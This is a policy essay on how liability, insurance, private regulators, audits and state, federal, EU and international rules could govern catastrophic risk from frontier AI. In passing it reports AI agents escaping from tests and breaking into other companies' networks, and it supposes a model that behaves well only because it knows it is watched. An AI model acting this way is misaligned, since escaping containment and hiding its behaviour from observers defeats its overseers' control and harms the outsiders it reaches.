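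But even under strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness, victims must still trace the harm to a particular developer's model. Courts also give developers little guidance. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most injury cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so judges rarely establish the facts or set a precedent. Ball adds that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day care providers and many others unable to afford or even find insurance.

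Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows a partial solution from nuclear power. The developer of the frontier model would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for a defined class of AI disasters. Exclusive liability means that victims would claim against the developer even if another company shared the blame. They would not have to work out what each company did, but they would still need to know whose model was involved.

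Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so Congress could weaken all of these proposals by preempting it, as the White House's March framework might.

### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of this "judgment-proof problem" in the 1980s. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarizes it, a party that cannot pay in full will disregard any liability beyond its assets and so take too little care, and its victims will not be fully compensated.

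Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $20 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion, or 5 percent of the expected harm. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $100 billion to society but would save the developer only $5 billion, so the developer would refuse to spend $6 billion on it. Its expected liability would probably be even lower in practice, because its shares would probably collapse after such a disaster and leave much less than $1 trillion for the victims.

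A negligence rule might work better here than strict liability. If courts reliably treated the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that paid the $6 billion for it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. It would avoid the full $10 billion in expected liability, so the precaution would be worth buying. But courts would have to know which precautions are reasonable, and liability was attractive because nobody in government had to know this.

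Trout mentions another effect that makes limited assets less of a problem. If a company harms people, they could claim the money it would otherwise have spent on safety, so precautions effectively cost the company slightly less than their price. But at a 1 percent risk of harm, the discount is only about 1 percent.

If a catastrophe killed most people or brought down the government, no court would be left to hear a claim, and a developer of any size that understood this would expect to pay nothing.

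### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts charge developers for part of the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happens. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation. If a developer caused a smaller accident that it could pay for, the court would add an amount for the much larger disaster the same conduct might have caused.

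In the illustration, ordinary liability leaves $190 billion of the expected harm uncovered. Suppose the developer's conduct also has a 20 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first, such as agents escaping from a test and disabling a few companies. If a court would then award $950 billion in punitive damages, the developer would expect to pay 20 percent of that, which is the missing $190 billion. But if the chance of the smaller accident were only 10 percent, the award would have to be $1.9 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause a smaller accident first.

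A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If it put the risk at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the award would fall from $950 billion to $95 billion, and AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He concedes that developers might otherwise prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could block the network connections that its agents used in their last escape without finding out why they tried to escape. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he calls these proposals much more controversial than his account of current law.

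Cristian Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the Constitution's Due Process Clause. He also doubts that an occasional, unpredictable award would tell developers clearly what to change. He would have the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk, which would give developers a reason to improve every year, not only after an accident. But the government would need enough expertise to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, which is most of what a regulator needs. Like the developer, the government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so the premium would really be a tax on risk.

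### When insurers reduce risk

By February 2026 Weil's plan also included compulsory liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The obvious objection is moral hazard, where a company takes less care once somebody else will pay for its accidents. In a 2025 article subtitled "The Case of Frontier AI", Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

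Insurers can improve safety only if companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout finds more room for improvement when a rare, severe accident hurts outsiders than when accidents hurt customers, who can go elsewhere or pay less. One of his examples of such a severe accident is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before its developer shuts it down. In 2026, the year after he wrote this, agents from several developers broke out of their tests, with milder results.

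Insurers also have to use the tools they have. They can inspect a company, charge it more for being careless or refuse to cover it. They sometimes pay for research too. American car insurers tested how well cars withstood crashes long before the federal safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. But insurers can also save money by helping clients avoid liability without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who buried damaging information about clients' security.

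Trout draws on studies of many industries to work out which of these is more likely:

| | Insurers do more to reduce risk | Insurers do less |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys the insurance | A few large companies | Many small customers |
| Possible losses | Rare and very large | Small and frequent |
| Type of insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its customers | A general insurer owned by investors |
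| Liability rule | Clear and strict | Based on fault, or unstable |
| Competition between insurers | One insurer keeps the benefits of its safety work | Rivals copy its work and undercut its prices |
| Knowledge of the risk | Insurers know the type of disaster, if not its probability | Nobody has thought of it, or harm appears decades later |

Insurance seems to have made companies more careful about oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but sometimes more careless about small, frequent pollution. In another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, though they were already safer than average. Trout does not estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

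Frontier AI developers are suitable customers for insurers, since they are a few large companies that could cause very large losses. It is much less clear that insurers understand the risk. They had not priced in the September 11 attacks or the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout replies that governments and markets did not foresee these events either, and that insurers improved quickly once they knew what kind of disaster to model.

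Trout doesn't expect useful insurance to appear on its own, because ordinary policies exclude most catastrophes and overconfident companies tend to buy too little cover. He recommends a narrow law requiring only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need about $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear harm. The cover could not come from an insurer the developer owns. He thinks a broader law that required $100 million of cover from many companies, and let the largest insure themselves, would achieve little.

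Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. Finding an insurer to sell that much would be harder, since Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten that if they don't, it will make insurance companies cover them jointly.

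A law that bars developers from operating without insurance would not be light-touch, because an insurer could in effect ban a new model by refusing to cover it.

### Why large developers might still be careless

Weil, and Trout in his earlier papers, had treated judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, as the main reason developers would take too little care. Trout changed his mind in 2025 after examining whether developers could pay damages of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral would probably go bankrupt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These judgments rest on accounts from mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic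 have grown quickly since.

Trout thinks other distortions matter at least as much for large developers:

- The race for market share rewards research that brings in customers soon, and preventing a rare catastrophe does not.
- Safety research costs a lot at the start, and competitors can use the results without paying for them.
- A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each has an incentive to rely on the others' caution.
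- Founders of young companies are often overconfident, and the one who is willing to move fastest is probably the one who most underestimates the danger.

He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

This is consistent with the illustration, in which a trillion-dollar developer ignored 95 percent of the harm, because that disaster was a thousand times larger than Trout's. A company worth $1 trillion would bear the full cost of Trout's $20 billion disaster but only 5 percent of the larger one. Judgment-proofness is therefore a minor problem for a large developer until damages approach the company's value, and a severe one beyond that point. Insurance would hardly help with the larger disaster, since an extra $20 billion of cover would raise the share that victims could recover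 from 5 to 5.1 percent.

Trout hopes that precautions against insurable catastrophes will also reduce the risk of worse ones, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a precaution like a secure test environment, which would hold back a weak agent and might hold back a stronger one. It is less convincing when a model behaves well in tests and small tasks because it can tell that people are watching.

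Insurance also does little about the race if insurers only set prices. A premium that exactly matches a developer's risk gives it the same choice between speed and safety as full liability would. Trout expects more from the conditions insurers attach to their policies. A single insurer for all frontier developers would have no stake in which one won, so it could demand the same minimum precautions from each. This would be close to a common safety rule, but it would slow development only if the insurer judged speed itself dangerous.

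### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose going further and letting private companies do the regulating. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they have a good way of achieving this outcome.
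3. Each AI company has to hire one of them and follow its rules, but can choose which.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and can take away their licenses.

Private regulators could pay engineers more than a government agency can and change their rules faster than a legislature. Competition for customers would also give them a reason to find cheaper ways of meeting the target. But they could compete by being lenient, so this approach works only if the government can tell when they fail.

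A government can judge a private regulator by its results when accidents are frequent, but this is very hard when they are rare. Suppose the government wants the risk of a disaster to be below 1 in 10,000 per developer each year, and a private regulator allows a risk of 1 in 100. If the regulator oversees five developers for ten years, there is still about a 60 percent chance that no disaster happens (0.99⁵⁰). Its record would then look perfect even though it had missed the target by a factor of a hundred. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would take much of the expertise that this system was meant to make unnecessary.

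California considered a voluntary version of the idea. Under the original SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. If a developer had its model certified, nobody could successfully sue it over an injury or property damage the model caused unless the harm was intentional. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the plan on free-market grounds but urged caution about who would do the certifying.

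The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected strongly to this immunity. It gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but put cars using it on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. The committee's analysis also warned of a "race to the bottom" between certifiers competing for business. Fathom, the group that proposed the bill, considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become a certifier.

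Senator Jerry McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. The state senate passed a later version by 31 votes to 7, according to his office's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final law, which no longer included the legal protection, on September 9, 2026. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, the court can treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

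Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI law after that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. It also reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared California would have a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

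Dropping the immunity removed the worst flaw in SB 813, because a careless developer can no longer use a certificate to avoid liability, but it also removed most of the reason to get certified. A developer may still want an audit to reassure customers or help its defense in court, but a developer that expects a bad result can skip it. The law will be more useful if California later makes audits compulsory, since the state will already have a way to recognize competent auditors.

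### Who chooses, pays and accredits the auditor

The White House Accord calls for its signatories to undergo an external audit, but each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, and both would have kept their promise. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter requirements could bring her company business, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the Accord, which is one page long.

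An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. California's criteria address this by banning payments that depend on the result of an audit. But the incentive remains, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year.

There is good evidence that such incentives matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

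Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund. But the safety of an AI model is harder to measure than a factory's emissions, and few organizations can evaluate frontier models. With so few auditors, random assignment would protect their independence less, particularly if their staff hoped to work for the developers later.

Alternatively, an insurer could choose and pay the auditor, which would then answer to a company that loses money when the auditor misses a fault. This incentive works only up to the policy limit, since an insurer with $2 billion at stake loses no more in a $20 trillion disaster than in a $2 billion one.

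The accreditor needs both technical and auditing skills. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and traditional auditors know how to check a company's controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC recently began offering a joint assessment that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. AIUC, Trout's employer, has good reason to want an effective standard if it insures the same agents, but it would also profit if the standard became compulsory.

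Even a competent and independent auditor needs to know how much risk is acceptable. The Accord lets the developer decide. An insurer would set the limit based on the losses it might have to pay for, which exclude most of the harm in a $20 trillion disaster. People at risk of harm that could never be fully compensated have a strong claim to decide, through their government, how much risk a developer may take.

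## The case for binding national rules

An insurer or auditor can hold a developer to a limit on risk, but neither has the authority to set that limit for everyone the risk affects. Supporters of binding rules want a government to set it. They also argue that a duty on every developer would keep careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage to careless ones, a problem that liability and insurance don't solve.

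In Gan's racing model, a developer loses about ten times as much by falling behind rivals as by earning its income later. A law that makes every developer run the same tests removes the larger loss, leaving each with only the cost of the tests and the delayed income.

Another argument for binding rules is that only the state, or a private body given legal powers by the state, can demand information from an unwilling company or order it to keep a model off the market. An auditor on contract sees only what the contract allows, and CAISI needs developers' permission to examine their models, so a developer with something to hide can refuse both. A court can demand documents, but only after someone has sued.

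### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

The mildest binding rules in force require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Developers of these models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

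New York's RAISE Act is similar but stricter in places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws with Illinois's SB 315. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the other two states can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires an independent audit.

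These laws make it illegal for a company to announce a safeguard and then quietly drop it under pressure from a rival, which previously risked only embarrassment. But the company still writes its own framework, and it has a reason to keep it vague, because it can be fined for missing one of twenty specific tests it promised, while a promise of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to break. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points to xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones document in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail in its competitors' frameworks.

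Incident reports are harder to water down, and they let a government learn from accidents that companies would rather keep quiet. Their value depends on what counts as an incident. The state laws mostly require a report only when there is actual harm, such as an injury or loss of property. If an agent escaped from a test and got into another company's network without hurting anyone, the escape might not count unless the agent also deceived its developer in the process.

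Stricter state bills have mostly failed, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the proposals that became law are modest and mirror what the industry already does. These laws can keep a developer from falling below current industry practice, but they do little to improve it.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

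The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

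The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Commission has not had these powers long enough to show how firmly it will use them.

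Whether a developer obeys a testing law depends heavily on the size of the fine. The developer in the first section's example would have been $15 million worse off if it had run a test that society needed. If a law required the test but set a one-time fine of $1 million, the developer would save money by paying the fine. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, so the company would run the test if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than 1 in 20.

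Even so, a developer can release a model without waiting for approval, and the Commission can object only afterward. That works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off, but it is too late for open weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and several of the break-ins of 2026 happened at that stage.

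### The Great American AI Act

The most ambitious American proposal of early 2026 was the draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would turn much of the state laws' approach into national law and add a system of licensed auditors. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but leaves out any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The heaviest duties again start above $500 million. Its main provisions on frontier AI are these:

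- **Risk plans.** Large developers would publish and follow a framework that covers how they decide to release a model and how they decide to use it internally.
- **Incident reports.** Developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a theft of model weights, a loss of control or any failure of a model's safeguards. The draft does not require anyone to have come to harm.
- **Audits.** Every six months, an auditor with a license from CAISI would check each large developer's compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate.
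- **Penalties.** Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued.
- **Funding.** CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts above normal government rates.
- **Preemption.** For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under ordinary injury law.

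Unlike audits under the White House Accord, these audits would apply a standard for acceptable risk set by the draft itself, so companies would no longer judge their own work. A developer's precautions are adequate under the draft if the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. This standard is loose. The developer that had a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion in harm created an expected harm of $200 billion. If its model promised $300 billion in benefits, an auditor could approve it even though a $6 billion precaution would have halved the risk. A duty to take every precaution that is worth its cost would be stricter, and the auditor wouldn't have to estimate the benefits of the whole model.

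Two clauses in the draft may also contradict each other. One bars any government from regulating an activity using information that a company gave CAISI about it. Under the other, CAISI receives the audit reports and refers problems to the Attorney General. A developer's lawyers could cite the first clause to keep the reports out of an enforcement case.

The sponsors mainly argue for a single national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican supporter Erin Houchin warns that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave America behind China while doing little for consumers. Trahan stresses the other side of the bargain, "real accountability" for the most powerful systems. The bargain makes sense for both sides, because developers would get one set of rules and the public would get audits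 that neither California nor New York requires.

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He praises it mainly because it would build federal expertise. If AI becomes as dangerous as many people expect, he argues, the federal government will have to regulate it, and it can't acquire the necessary skills in a few months. Illinois's audit law shows the limits of what a state can do. It requires auditors with "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit authority to write detailed rules, and developers hire and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The draft would let federal officials write rules on conflicts of interest, set a minimum quality for published frameworks and revoke auditors' licenses.

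He finds two weaknesses in the safety provisions. The draft doesn't clearly require a developer to act if an auditor finds its precautions inadequate. The draft also protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law, although a developer could endanger the public without breaking any law. Trahan's office indicated it might fix both problems.

Bullock opposes the draft because it would preempt state laws. Judges have tended to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded, so he expects them to strike down laws that developers could obey only by changing how they train a model. He thinks the draft would almost certainly block a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might block many states' chatbot protections for children. It would also prevent stronger laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029 as the danger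 becomes more obvious. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes critics who make the same complaint, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Bullock's point about future laws is more serious than the one about child safety, for which the sponsors could easily add an exception. Three years is a long time in this field, twice the 18 months in which AI Futures Project thinks AI could go from automating engineering to surpassing all human scientists. But a state law is valuable only if the state can enforce it well, and Bullock himself doubts that states can run a complicated audit system. A narrower clause that blocked state rules only where the national law has a substitute would give up much less.

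### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors largely adopted that solution in July. Obernolte introduced a shorter bill on July 23, with Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on jobs and research meant to win votes.

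The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers by how much they spend as well as how much they earn:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A risk framework, a yearly compliance audit and regular reports on the risks of internal use |
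| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | A licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months on whether precautions are adequate |

Each group also has the duties of those above it in the table. The assessor sends its findings to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot revise them first. But each developer chooses its own assessor from those with a license, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes. The bill also protects assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit willful misconduct. This should make it easier to recruit assessors, but it leaves them with the threat of losing their license as the main reason to be strict. Assigning assessors at random, which made the auditors in Gujarat more truthful, would fit easily into the same system.

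The largest change would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A first order could last up to 45 days. A full order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

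The government had already improvised a similar power on June 12, when it invoked export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Anthropic got no hearing, and the legal basis was questionable. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to court. People who fear state control of AI therefore have a reason to support this part of the bill, since the government has shown that it will act even without such a statute.

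The protections are incomplete. A court generally could not review the first order until the secretary had issued a full one. On Gan's figures, a 45-day suspension would cut a developer's odds against each rival by about 11 percent, enough to make the power worth abusing. The bill's definition of "imminent" as "present or impending" is also vague. A secretary might apply it to any model that could help someone make a weapon, or only to a disaster about to happen. The current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety, according to Bullock, so he may be as likely to neglect the power as to abuse it.

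The FRONTIER Act would preempt less state law than the June draft. States could not set their own requirements for developers on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, but they could still protect children and regulate the use of AI. However, the new preemption clause has no end date. It also appears to bar states from requiring developers to get an outside body's approval before releasing a model, although the bill creates no routine national approval process instead.

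On the day Obernolte introduced his bill, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) described a rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The requirement matters because an emergency order to stop a model does no good if the company has lost the means to stop it.

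### Congress in the fall of 2026

None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Senators pursued several AI bills that month. Negotiators from both parties wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. John Kennedy, another Republican, tried and failed to pass an AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate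 over superintelligence risks*.

The negotiations had stalled by September 29, the day Trump signed the Accord, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. A Republican objection that day also blocked a bill from Democrat Mark Warner that would have required reviews of AI models. Warner promised to keep trying, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so the failure of Kennedy's and Warner's bills is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Any bill not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

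### Approval before the next step

Under all the laws and bills above, a developer may normally go ahead unless someone stops it. Safety-case approval reverses this. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a maximum level of risk.
2. The developer lists the ways in which its model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, it gives evidence that the model lacks the necessary ability, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.
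3. The regulator looks for gaps in the argument, repeats some of the tests and asks for more evidence where it has doubts.
4. The developer may train, use or release the model only after the regulator accepts the case, and has to reopen the case if something important changes.

Under this requirement, developers would still compete to be first, but they would need a convincing safety case to proceed. A company that had neglected safety research would have to wait while a better-prepared rival went ahead, so companies would have a commercial reason to invest in safety as well as speed.

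AI Futures Project, whose forecasters supplied the 75 percent risk in Gan's model, includes safety-case approval among its 2026 proposals for pacing American developers. It judges that approval would reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan calculates that a common rule delaying development by up to a year would reduce it less, to 47 percent. AI Futures Project's estimate still leaves so high a risk that approval alone would be far from sufficient.

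Both numbers are expert guesses, and the reduction may be more informative than the starting point. Going from 75 to 40 percent removes about 63 percent of the total hazard, as Gan measures it. If approval removed the same share of the hazard from a lower starting point, an initial risk of 25 percent would fall to about 10 percent, and an initial risk of 10 percent would fall to about 4 percent. Someone much less worried than AI Futures Project could therefore still think approval worthwhile, depending on how long it took and what benefits it delayed.

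The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to write a fully convincing safety case for a frontier model, as Bengio and colleagues' findings imply. A strict regulator would have to refuse every application, effectively banning new frontier models until the science improved. A lenient one would approve weak arguments, and the public might trust its approval more than it deserved.

### Outdated thresholds

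Critics of binding rules argue that any threshold will soon be out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A small company could then build a model as capable as those that worry Congress today without being covered by the rules.

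The FRONTIER Act deals badly with dangerous models that fall below its thresholds. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could bring such a model back under the law. This protects small developers from rules that gradually spread to them, but it rests on the assumption that the danger will always lie with bigger models. The EU's approach is better suited to the problem because the Commission can change the threshold and can also designate an individual model based on its capabilities.

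Revenue is a poor measure of danger. The June draft would not have covered a company that raised $20 billion from investors and sold nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, that company would have to report incidents and could receive an emergency order, but without $50 million in revenue it would not count as a large developer, however much it spent. Replacing "both" with "either" in the bill's definition of a large developer would fix this.

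### Expertise

Another common objection is that agencies do not understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. The objection applies just as much to the audits in the two House bills. Funding is also short. CAISI's $300 million over three years would be at most 3 percent of what a single "very large" developer spends on AI development in that time.

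The rules differ in how much expertise the government needs to enforce them. An official can tell whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours without understanding the model. An audit shifts most of the technical work to private specialists, but someone in government has to be able to recognize a bad auditor. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the model is safe, and finding a flaw in an argument is usually easier than constructing the argument. Approving a safety case still requires the most skill from officials, because they have to decide whether the argument is good enough.

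The agencies' lack of expertise is a reason to introduce the rules in stages. Incident reports would show officials how models fail, which would help them judge audits, and several years of audits would prepare them to judge safety cases. But this might take longer than the technology allows. Waiting until the agencies are ready would not help, because they have little reason to hire experts for work they have no authority to do.

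### Speed

The last objection comes from people who want stricter rules. They argue that disclosure laws, like the Accord's audits, do not limit how fast a developer can move.

The state lawmakers who had just written and passed the country's three strongest frontier AI laws did not seem to expect those laws to be enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to slow development under an independently verified agreement, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener). Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), says that such coordination is "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

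Emergency orders can stop one developer temporarily, but they don't help when every model is slightly too risky without being an emergency. Safety-case approval slows development if it applies early enough. If a developer needed approval only to release a model, it could keep using more powerful ones internally to speed up its research, and the race would continue out of public view. Approval would therefore have to come before internal use, or before training.

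The most direct answer is a legal limit on how much computing power developers may use for training or research, a common rule like the one in Gan's model. Officials would need less judgment to apply it than to review a safety case, because they would measure computing power instead of assessing an argument. But an American limit would bind only developers within reach of American law, and a government that expects Chinese developers to catch up in the meantime will be reluctant to impose one alone.

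## The case for international coordination

American audits, licenses, voluntary pacts and limits on computing power would not bind a developer in Beijing. Conditions of sale like the EU's do little to constrain a company that sells nothing in Europe, or a criminal who downloads that company's model.

An AI model released in one country can cause harm in others. *Open-weight models*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive them, and in the test the model turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download the model, whatever rules their own government has for developers.

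Supporters of international coordination argue that governments have to agree on limits because none of them can impose limits alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a "race to the bottom" inside a country, but that this is hard to do beyond its borders. The Trump administration concludes instead that the United States should not restrain itself, because doing so would hand the lead to China. That argument holds only if China is close behind, would keep going at full speed if American developers slowed down, and is no more careful than they are.

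### How close China is

China has far less computing power than the United States. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects that it will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

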